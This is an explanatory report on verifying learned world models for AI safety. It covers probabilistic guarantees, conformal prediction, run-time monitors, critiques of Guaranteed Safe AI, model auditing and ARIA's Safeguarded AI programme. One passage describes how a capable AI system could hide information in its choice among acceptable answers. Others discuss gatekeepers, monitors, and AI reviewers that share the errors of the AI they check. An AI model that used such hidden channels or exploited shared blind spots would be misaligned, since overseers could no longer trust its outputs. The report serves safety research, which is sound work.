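The FDA expects stricter performance requirements and more documentation for high-risk models, and may ask for very little about some low-risk ones. Developers rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the model, so a better model doesn't lower that rating. Adding an independent check reduces the model's influence, so developers need less evidence.

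The draft is not binding, and the FDA's list of AI publications still showed the January 2025 version in mid-2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten broad principles for AI in drug development, which the law firm McGuireWoods describes as a sign of future guidance. In June 2026, the FDA also published draft guidance on using mechanistic models to choose doses for a drug's first trials in people, according to its list of *Newly Added Guidance Documents*.

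### Applying these standards to learned models

The first steps of this framework suit any kind of model because they are about the decision. The evidence is harder to transfer from one kind of model to another. A specialist can notice that glucagon is missing from the equations of the 2008 diabetes simulator, but reviewers of a neural network depend more on tests of its outputs. Well-established physics also gives some reason to trust predictions slightly outside the tested conditions, where a neural network can predict badly, as the insulin forecaster did.

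The FDA's draft asks for training data that are relevant, accurate, complete and traceable, and for continued checks in case new inputs differ from the old ones. Each entry in our hospital's records could be accurate and traceable even though the records omit how ill the patients looked. When a company wants to use a learned model to answer what-if questions, reviewers should therefore also ask how people chose the actions in the data.

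Some uses don't need an answer to that question. In the FDA's first example, every earlier participant took the drug and stayed in hospital, so p is 1 and the upper and lower bounds coincide. Apart from sampling error, the records can show how often the reaction occurs in each kind of patient. But because no participant went home, they can't show how much worse the reaction would be there.

Under the framework, Guaranteed Safe AI would also have high requirements for its world models. The verifier's certificate depends on the model, so the model's influence is high by design, and an error could have severe consequences. Engineers can reduce that influence by adding protections that don't depend on the model, such as an overflow pipe on the tank wide enough to carry away everything the valve lets in.

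## What does a proof about a learned model guarantee in the real world?

A proof about a learned model guarantees that a system meets its safety specification as long as the model is right. If the model may be wrong, the guarantee weakens with every step the system takes. Researchers have several ways to limit this weakening, and in 2026 they used some to certify robots and drones over short periods. They disagree about whether the approach can ever cover the harms people fear most from advanced AI.

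### How errors in the model weaken a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose a controller provably stays safe for n steps according to the model. Suppose also that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The model is then right for the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, for the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The proof applies for as long as the model is right, so the controller really stays safe for n steps with probability at least

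(1 − ε)^n.

| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step supports only a 37% guarantee of safety over 1,000 steps. A 99% guarantee requires an error rate per step, ε, of about 0.00001. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, because many errors are harmless. But if we know only the overall error rate at each step, and not the rate given that the model has been right so far, the guarantee over n steps falls to 1 − nε, which is zero for ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps.

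By the rule for clean tests in an earlier section, showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.00001 takes about 300,000 independent test steps without an error. A tank controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year, so a 99% guarantee for one year would need about 300 years of testing without an error, or a year of such testing on 300 identical tanks. The tests must also resemble real use. Developers who keep adjusting a controller until it passes the verifier may end up with one that passes because of the model's errors.

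It can also be hard to say when a model is wrong. If the model gives the valve a 10% chance of sticking, seeing it stick once doesn't refute the model. The bound is easier to use when the model predicts a range, because the model is then wrong whenever the next state falls outside that range.

*Conformal prediction* can add such a range to any model. Suppose we compare 99 predictions of the water level with readings that were not used to train the model, and the largest error is 3 litres. If the next case comes from the same source as those 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is the largest is therefore at most 1%, so a range of 3 litres either side of the prediction contains the true level with probability at least 99%.

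*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to plan safely with a world model learned from camera images. To limit the risk of failure to δ over T steps, it allows a risk of δ/T at each step. A 1% risk over 1,000 steps allows a risk of one in 100,000 per step, which requires at least 99,999 held-out transitions. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite margin of error, and the planner can't certify anything.

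Adding up the risk of every step can be too cautious, because one bad run may contain many errors. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) instead record the largest weighted error in each complete run. In principle, 99 held-out runs are enough for a range that holds throughout a new run with probability 99%. This doesn't save much data, since 99 runs of 1,000 steps contain 99,000 transitions, but it can make the range narrower.

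A range from conformal prediction can also omit the outcome that matters most. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that such a range contains the next outcome with the stated probability but can leave out much of what could happen. For the tank, a 90% range could exclude every outcome in which the valve sticks.

### Making a guarantee survive an imperfect model

One approach is to check the controller against several models. For the tank controller that sends "close" from 70 litres on, the risk of overflow is one in 10,000 if valve failures are independent, but one in ten if a valve that sticks has jammed. A verifier that requires a risk of at most one in 1,000 under both models will not certify the controller, which is the right result until someone inspects the valve. If the verifier instead weights the models by their probabilities, the controller still narrowly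 fails when the probability of jamming is only 1%, because the combined risk is about 1.1 in 1,000.

A proof that covers a set of models protects people only if the set includes a model close enough to the truth. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a related method that replaces a working controller only if the new one is provably at least as good under every model that fits the data. The method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale beyond fairly small environments.

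A *sound abstraction*, a simpler model that allows for everything the real system might do, can give a guarantee without a list of models. For the tank, the simpler model might have a single rule, that the level rises or falls by at most 10 litres a minute. If the tank starts at 60 litres, this model allows any level from 50 to 70 litres after one minute and from 20 to 100 after four. The tank therefore can't overflow within four minutes, whether the valve works, sticks or jams.

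After five minutes, the simpler model allows 110 litres, so it can no longer rule out an overflow, even though a working controller would probably have closed the valve by then. A sound abstraction gives up detail for reliability, but one that is too loose can't be used to prove anything useful. The rule also has to be true. An engineer can justify it from the width of the pipes, but no number of past readings could prove it, and it would be false if somebody filled the tank with a hose.

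The same idea works for some human behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot's model allows a worker to move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. If the robot's arm takes half a second to stop, it must start braking before the worker comes within a metre of its reach. The proof then covers a worker who trips or turns back, without anyone having to predict either, but not one who runs at 4 metres a second. Conversation is much harder, because people might do almost anything after reading a message, and no message can be proved safe under a model that allows every reaction.

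When a model compresses the state, researchers can also *measure the abstraction error*, which is how far the compressed model's predictions differ from what happens. Suppose a model treats 80, 90 and 100 litres as a single state, "high". With the valve open and the command "close", the risk of overflow in the next minute is 10% at 100 litres and zero at the other two levels. If one "high" record in ten came from 100 litres, the model will predict a 1% risk at all three levels, and its average error on the records will be under 2 percentage points. But if a new controller keeps the tank at 100 litres, the actual risk will be ten times the predicted risk.

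Current estimates of abstraction error often assume that the agent will keep visiting the same situations, which Delgrange considers a general weakness. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut that the model predicts is safe, although the data contain almost nothing about the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the estimate as the robot moves around, and marking places like the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. The proposal is a research agenda and doesn't have a working system yet.

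### Checking the model while it is in use

A guarantee depends less on the original model if a *run-time monitor* compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup controller when they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply turning off the main controller may be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must be recertified or shut down.

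An alarm can come too late. Suppose the valve has jammed open with the tank at 80 litres. The first failed "close" takes the level to 90, which has a 1 in 10 chance under the model, so it doesn't justify an alarm. The second takes it to 100, which has only a 1 in 100 chance. If the emergency backup valve takes two minutes to close, an alarm at this point can't prevent the overflow.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, suggests a design that avoids this problem (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). At every step, the system checks that the backup could still rescue it after the main controller's next action. The level rises by at most 10 litres a minute, so the emergency valve needs 20 litres of spare room, and one more minute of normal operation needs another 10. The main controller can therefore keep control up to 70 litres and must hand over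 above that. The proof covers only three minutes, but the system can repeat the check for years. The guarantee no longer depends on how well the main controller's learned model predicts the valve.

Some risk remains, because the rule about 10 litres must hold and the emergency valve must work every time. Both are much easier to inspect than a neural network. But the design works only where a rescue is possible, and nobody can take back a released virus or a published password.

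### What researchers have verified so far

Most proofs about learned models use *reachability analysis*, which tracks a range of possible states instead of a single one. Suppose a tank holds between 78 and 82 litres, and the learned model predicts that it loses 10 litres a minute while the valve is closed, with an error of up to 1 litre a minute. The tank will hold between 67 and 73 litres after one minute, and between 56 and 64 after two. If the range never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. But the range tends to grow, and it is hard to calculate exactly for a neural network.

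In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) calculate a range that is certain to contain every state a neural network could predict. At each step, they find linear functions that provably bound the network's output from above and below. They also penalise wide ranges during training, which makes a network easier to verify but slightly less accurate. A planner used the method with learned models to push a T-shaped block in simulation and with a real robot.

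The largest test covered six simulated drones with 72 state variables for 100 steps (two seconds of flight), and the calculation took 0.2 seconds. The certified ranges for the drones' positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated flights, so they weren't excessively wide. For a ten-jointed arm, the certified ranges were nearly twice as wide as the simulated ones in one direction, and splitting the starting range into 512 pieces reduced this to 1.4 times. On drone flights five times as long as the usual ones, the calculation produced infinite ranges in 42% of cases, or 24% with splitting.

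Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold "with respect to the learned dynamics", not for the real block. They suggest adding margins from conformal prediction. Ma and colleagues and Nath and colleagues both add such margins.

Ma and colleagues tested controllers in seven settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying a drone. They trained each controller both to earn rewards and to stay provably safe for longer. Their method gave the strongest provable safety guarantees of those they compared, and its controllers still earned high rewards. The guarantees are probabilistic, cover a fixed number of steps, and depend on future runs starting in the same kinds of situations as the test runs.

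In Nath and colleagues' system, even the safety specification is partly learned. A second network classifies whether the model's latent state breaks a rule, such as a limit on how high a robot may lift a cube. The researchers trained this network on labelled pictures and calibrated it as well. The planner must also stay within a region that resembles the calibration data. In simulated and real robot tasks, the system was safer and reached more goals than the methods they compared it with. But its guarantee still assumes that the model's errors while the robot is working are like those in the calibration data. The researchers collected varied data to make this assumption more plausible, but that doesn't prove it holds.

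Some systems have a structure that makes them much easier to verify. A system is *monotone* if starting with more of something never leads to less of it later. With the same commands, a fuller tank stays at least as full, so if 70 litres is a safe starting level, every lower level is safe too. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi and Zamani, 2026) uses this property to check only the boundary between safe and unsafe states. When the method succeeds, the number of simulator runs it needs grows in proportion to the size of the problem, while other methods based on data often need exponentially more as the number of state variables rises. The user has to know that the system is monotone, and many systems aren't, including a pendulum, which swings further to the right a moment later if it is pulled further to the left.

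Some older engineering models came with guarantees. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, recalls a system from the early 2010s that controlled the temperature of a research data centre. It learned a few typical temperature patterns from about a hundred measurement points, predicted how they would respond to the air conditioning, and calculated in advance how wrong each prediction could be. Ghosh argues that learned world models should meet the same standard by either predicting the result of every action within a certified tolerance or reporting that they can't. But the older guarantees relied on constants that engineers measured separately for each building, and covered only seconds.

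The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that proving a learned robot controller meets a more complex specification usually means not only handling a smaller system but also making stronger assumptions about the environment.

### Is the world too complicated?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, was free of certain bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from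 50% to 40%.

Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that safety needs an accurate model but not an exact one. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and show that none lets the virus in. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but that is better than missing a virus that can infect people.

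The reply greatly reduces the amount of simulation, but the resulting proof would guarantee less than people need. The calculations still require a reliable model of how proteins interact. And as Dickson points out, checking the cell's surface would miss harmful DNA that someone inserted directly into the cell with a gene-editing tool. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, describes a much simpler specification, under which a DNA synthesis machine may make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine meets this specification. The board would then make the biological judgement, and researchers would have to wait for it to approve any new sequence.

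In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. That is true, but moving the problem can be useful. A list of approved sequences, or the width of an overflow pipe, is easier to check than every possible output of an AI system. Moving the problem into a neural network with millions of weights helps much less.

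### Unknown starting points

Even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of whatever it predicts. Dickson notes that scientists who mapped a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce a million times as much, and a model might need all of it to predict a person's behavior exactly.

Ammann answers that a proof can start from a range of possible states, as reachability analysis does. This works well for the tank, where an initial uncertainty of 2 litres is still 2 litres an hour later if the flows are known. Chaotic systems are harder to handle this way because small uncertainties grow quickly. If an uncertainty of a millimetre doubles at every step, it exceeds a metre after ten steps and a kilometre after twenty. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for well-understood systems without much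 chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

### Harms that are hard to specify

A verifier also needs a precise definition of harm, which can be hard to give. Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up.

Ammann replies that a specification needn't capture everything people value. It can list states the system must avoid, or require only that a backup can still take over. Such a specification is enough for a tank or a power grid. For chatbots, Ammann agrees with Dickson that formally specifying safety looks intractable.

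A capable AI system could also hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. If 1,024 plans are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the system can only give that answer or decline. This would stop the system from hiding information in its choice among acceptable answers, but few practical tasks have exactly one. For the rest, Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the system has.

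### Does every safety method have the same problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if no model can be accurate enough to support a guarantee, presumably no other method can ensure safety either.

The first part of this argument is convincing when people can read the model's assumptions, such as the assumption that valve failures are independent. If the model is a neural network, the only explicit assumption is that the network is correct, which is hardly more transparent than the assumptions behind a test. The second part is weaker, because other methods may rely on less demanding assumptions. For example, a company that keeps an AI system away from the laboratory doesn't need a model of everything the system might do there.

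Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a system carrying out such a plan needs only one that works, and can change it along the way, while a verifier must account for everything a system might do. The attacking system's world model may also be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret.

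A guarantee under the proposal can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, and Ammann says plainly that the proposal doesn't promise complete safety. Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim. Dickson, for example, writes that its advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Hatfield-Dodds responded to Ammann that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but not of the method, since the proof depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits.

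Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann proposes cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware, and accepts that people would need to be able to trust that hardware. Someone would still have to inspect the hardware, so independent verification would be possible but harder than checking a mathematical proof.

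The most serious remaining disagreement is about which problems the approach can solve. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The robot and drone results from 2026 partly answer that challenge by showing that useful proofs about learned models are possible. These proofs cover short tasks with simple rules, such as staying below a height limit, so they don't yet answer the complaint about general AI.

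Ammann's best reply is that many narrow guarantees, such as those for software, power grids and water systems, could together leave a hostile person or AI system with fewer ways to do damage, even if nobody could prove anything about the AI system itself. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI systems safe.

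## Can people audit large learned models, and can AI help?

People can audit small models and well-defined parts of large ones, but there is little evidence that reading a large model from end to end reliably finds its errors. AI can do much of the search for errors, but an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that built the model. Its findings are therefore most useful when people can confirm them without trusting either system.

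### Auditing six equations

Hosgood (2026), in *Why build a categorical model?*, rebuilt a published model of how the body fights a respiratory virus as a formal diagram, so that people from other fields could point to a part that sounded wrong. The model has six variables: virus (V), healthy target cells (T), infected cells (I), interferons (F, proteins that infected cells release as a defence), B-cells (B) and antibodies (A). Each has an equation for its rate of change. Three of them are

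dV/dt = pI − cV − μVA − βVT,

dI/dt = β′VT − δI − κIF,

dB/dt = m₁V(1 − B) − m₂B.

In the first equation, infected cells produce virus at rate p. Virus disappears on its own (c), when antibodies bind to it (μ), and when it enters healthy cells (β). The six equations have 16 constants in all, so an auditor has plenty to check even in a model this small.

| What to check | What to ask | In the immune model |
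|---|---|---|
| Variables | What does each one measure? | B stops growing at 1, so it is a share of some maximum and not a count of cells |
| Causal links | What real process does each term describe? | Infected cells die, produce virus and produce interferon, which could be one process or three |
| Omitted factors | What else could change the outcome? | There is no variable for killer T-cells, which destroy infected cells |
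| Range of validity | Where do the equations stop making sense? | V never quite reaches zero, so an infection can regrow from a thousandth of a virus particle |
| Data sources | Where did each constant come from? | A constant fitted to one virus may be wrong for another |
| Changes between versions | What changed, and which checks did someone repeat? | A new decay rate for antibodies changes how long protection lasts, so old forecasts of reinfection need redoing |

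The causal links need the most thought. If an infected cell releases virus and interferon by bursting, the terms for cell death, new virus and new interferon all describe one process. If it releases them while it is alive, the terms describe three processes. The equations are the same in both cases, but a drug that halved the rate of cell death would also halve the production of virus in the first case, whereas in the second, infected cells would live longer and make more virus. Hosgood's diagrams can show which case the modeller means.

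Hosgood also lists mistakes made along the way, including arrows between the wrong boxes, swapped labels, a missing term, and a misspelt "inteferon" that created a second box. The slides contain another mistake where they pick out the terms for infection. The signs are reversed, so infection creates virus and healthy cells and removes infected cells.

Software can prevent many of these slips. Topos Institute's *CatColab* lets people build a model once and then simulate it or search it for feedback loops, without copying it into equations by hand. People still need to compare the model with what they meant. *The call for open science in modeling* (Ringuette, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a collection of conceptual, formal and implemented versions, and an error can enter between any two of them. Collaborators may also hold different assumptions without realising it, as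 Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) warns.

Larger models quickly become too much for one person to review. At ten minutes a rule, a reviewer could read a program of 200 rules in about 33 hours. Checking every pair of rules for conflicts, at ten minutes a pair, would take more than a year and a half of full-time work.

### Do people catch mistakes in models they can read?

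The best-known evidence is discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw how the formula worked, such as that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

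People who were shown the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature version with its workings hidden, even though following the formula would have made them more accurate.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

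| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

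Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. The last two experiments support this explanation and suggest two easy remedies, asking reviewers for their own prediction first and pointing out unusual cases.

These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, which is a different job from auditing a model. The researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the formula, and used it to decide which apartment to invent. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing inside a model can therefore help a specialist find cases where it will fail, even if it doesn't help someone use it to make a decision.

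Later studies also found that showing people more about a model isn't enough. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people forecast demand for bicycles. The average error was 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with a black box, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when explanations made the mistakes easy to spot.

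Safety specifications can be hard to check even when they are short. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. The rules contained 17 to 49 symbols. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed losing plans.

The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People were especially likely to approve rules that allowed the robots to lose, and they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications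 interpretable, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

A slower, more structured review seems to work better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher who knew the proof language Lean compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions, one component at a time. The reviewer had to support each reported error with a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. The review found errors in 21 problems. Attempts to prove the programs correct exposed four errors, one of which the reviewer had missed. Easy problems had a higher error rate (9.7%) than hard ones (5.5%), so auditors shouldn't skip the parts that look simple.

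People who can't read a specification can still judge examples. The method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) shows them possible sequences of events so they can say which are acceptable. For the tank, they might decide whether the level may reach 95 litres for one minute. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) compared multiple-choice questions with asking people for a program's correct output. In a study of 18 computer science students, the multiple-choice questions seemed to reduce confusion and mistakes. Examples can still miss a rare case, just as random games missed a rule of the chess-like game described earlier.

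### Does readability cost accuracy?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a model can be readable without being less accurate. Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three simple rules based on age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. The rules are also easier to apply correctly. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

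Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Reading the models' results helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how people had collected it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Both examples use tables whose columns already have clear meanings, and Rudin's argument is strongest for data like this. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that accuracy nearly always suffers if a model has to be extremely small. A world model that must predict hundreds of quantities after many possible actions probably won't fit into three rules. In the robot experiments described earlier, readable programs matched a neural network on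 average but did much worse at pushing a block.

A readable model may also be only one of several that fit the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, studied models that add up a separate curve for each variable. Different training methods produced equally accurate models whose curves contradicted one another, so someone who read just one model could get a clear but wrong explanation. Models that used few variables could also miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

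The case for a trade-off is strongest for models of people and economies. COMPAS and the three rules are equally accurate, but neither is necessarily very accurate, because much of what affects a person's life isn't recorded in any table. An economy contains millions of people who respond to policies, forecasts and one another. A model short enough to read has to leave out most of this, but a larger one may capture some of it.

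People who want to use readable models for safety recognise this limit. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) looked for first applications that scientists already understood in principle and that were not too sensitive to their starting conditions. Dalrymple also warned that even a transparent model of crime or social outcomes can hide bias in its structure and constants. In the programme's later *Safeguarded AI* plan, Ammann (2026) includes economics among the possible applications, but says that checks there may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". For example, an auditor could check that every pound someone spends is a pound someone else receives, but a model could pass this test and still be badly wrong about how a tax cut affects employment.

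### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The programme is the largest attempt described here to put auditable world models into practice. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed it with £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

Under the 2024 plan, AI would help experts write mathematical models of systems such as power grids and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within limits proved safe according to those models. Because the proofs would depend on these models, Dalrymple required teams of people to audit the models, and wanted a modelling language that both people and proof software could use.

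ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop specialised machine learning. The organisation's tasks included training AI to extract models from scientific papers and measurements, or to propose them from data alone, and training AI to prove safety properties.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled this part before choosing an organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading general-purpose model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund seemed likely to be developed without its money. ARIA moved the money to tools that any AI could use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped the planned next phase of work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, where the need was more urgent, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

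Ammann's plan, published in May 2026, gives people a narrower job. AI systems write the models, programs and proofs, and software checks the proofs. People concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a proof can't show that these are right. The plan proposes tools that would:

- search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to show to a reviewer;
- record who or what made each choice, and why;
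- compare versions by meaning, so that a conflict is reported as a broken requirement and not just as different lines of text;
- monitor whether new observations still fit the model.

For the tank, such a tool might show an engineer a simulated run in which the valve sticks twice, to draw attention to the assumption that failures are independent.

Results from general models have since justified much of ARIA's bet on proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The bet on world models looks less certain, since even the best language model usually missed the altered physical law in the exploration test described earlier. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that the programme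 has stepped back from machine learning for world models in its new plan, and that the question still matters. Vilkinsons runs HASH, a company that leads the programme's work on how people and AI collaborate and sells its own modelling software.

The programme is due to run until the end of 2027, and its results so far are early. A team led by HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. HASH is also developing Petrinaut, an editor for diagrams of how things move through a process. ARIA's accounts of the programme don't describe a trial of whether people find more errors with the new tools. The apartment experiments show why such a trial is needed and suggest a design in which two groups of auditors get the same faulty model, but only one group gets the tool.

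### When the author and the reviewer are both AI

An AI reviewer could check every pair of rules in a 200-rule program, and the bugs that Claude found show that AI can catch what people miss. But an AI reviewer adds much less protection if it shares the false beliefs of the AI that built the model. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in a model, and a reviewer usually misses one mistake in ten. If their errors are independent, about ten mistakes will remain. If 60 of the mistakes come from a false belief that the reviewer shares, it will miss those 60 and about four of the other 40.

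Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate overall or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Using a different type of model as the reviewer may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for grading.

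Some errors that AI reviewers share can be detected without knowing the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives two reviewers a pair of claims of which exactly one is true. For example, the claims might be that the tank can overflow within two minutes and that it can't. If both reviewers accept both claims, they share an error. This test can't detect a false belief that both reviewers hold consistently. Reading the reviewers' activations may not help either, because errors in those readings were at least as correlated as errors in their answers.

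The order in which a reviewer sees the requirement and the model also matters. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models a requirement and a program that violated it, and asked for a formal specification. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a well-formed specification that matched the requirement. In fewer cases, the faulty program passed verification. This happened more often because the language model had copied the program's mistake into the specification than because the specification was too weak. An AI reviewer should therefore write its tests from the requirement before it sees the model, much as people did better when they estimated a price before seeing the formula.

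The safest findings are those that anyone can confirm. If an AI reviewer claims that a model is wrong, it can supply a case for people to run, as the reviewer did for *AuXSpec*. If an AI author claims that a model has some property, it can supply a proof for a small, well-tested program to check. Neither requires trusting the AI, but someone still has to read the proven statement to see whether it is useful. For example, it may be easy to prove that the water level is always a number, but people would learn nothing about floods from that proof.

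Automatic tests can catch some specifications that are too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) checks whether a specification accepts correct behaviour and rejects deliberately altered versions. Its verdicts matched those of two experienced programmers for 67 of 100 specifications, so it can help people decide which specifications to read first, but it can't replace their review.

Auditors can measure reviewers in a similar way, by inserting mistakes into copies of a model and counting how many each reviewer finds. An AI that finds 45 of 50 inserted mistakes deserves some trust, though real mistakes may be harder to find. New measurements are a more independent check, because neither AI influenced them. They can show that a prediction is wrong even when the author and every reviewer agree with it. To work out why it is wrong, people may still need someone who knows the plant and remembers, for example,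 that rain leaks into the tank.
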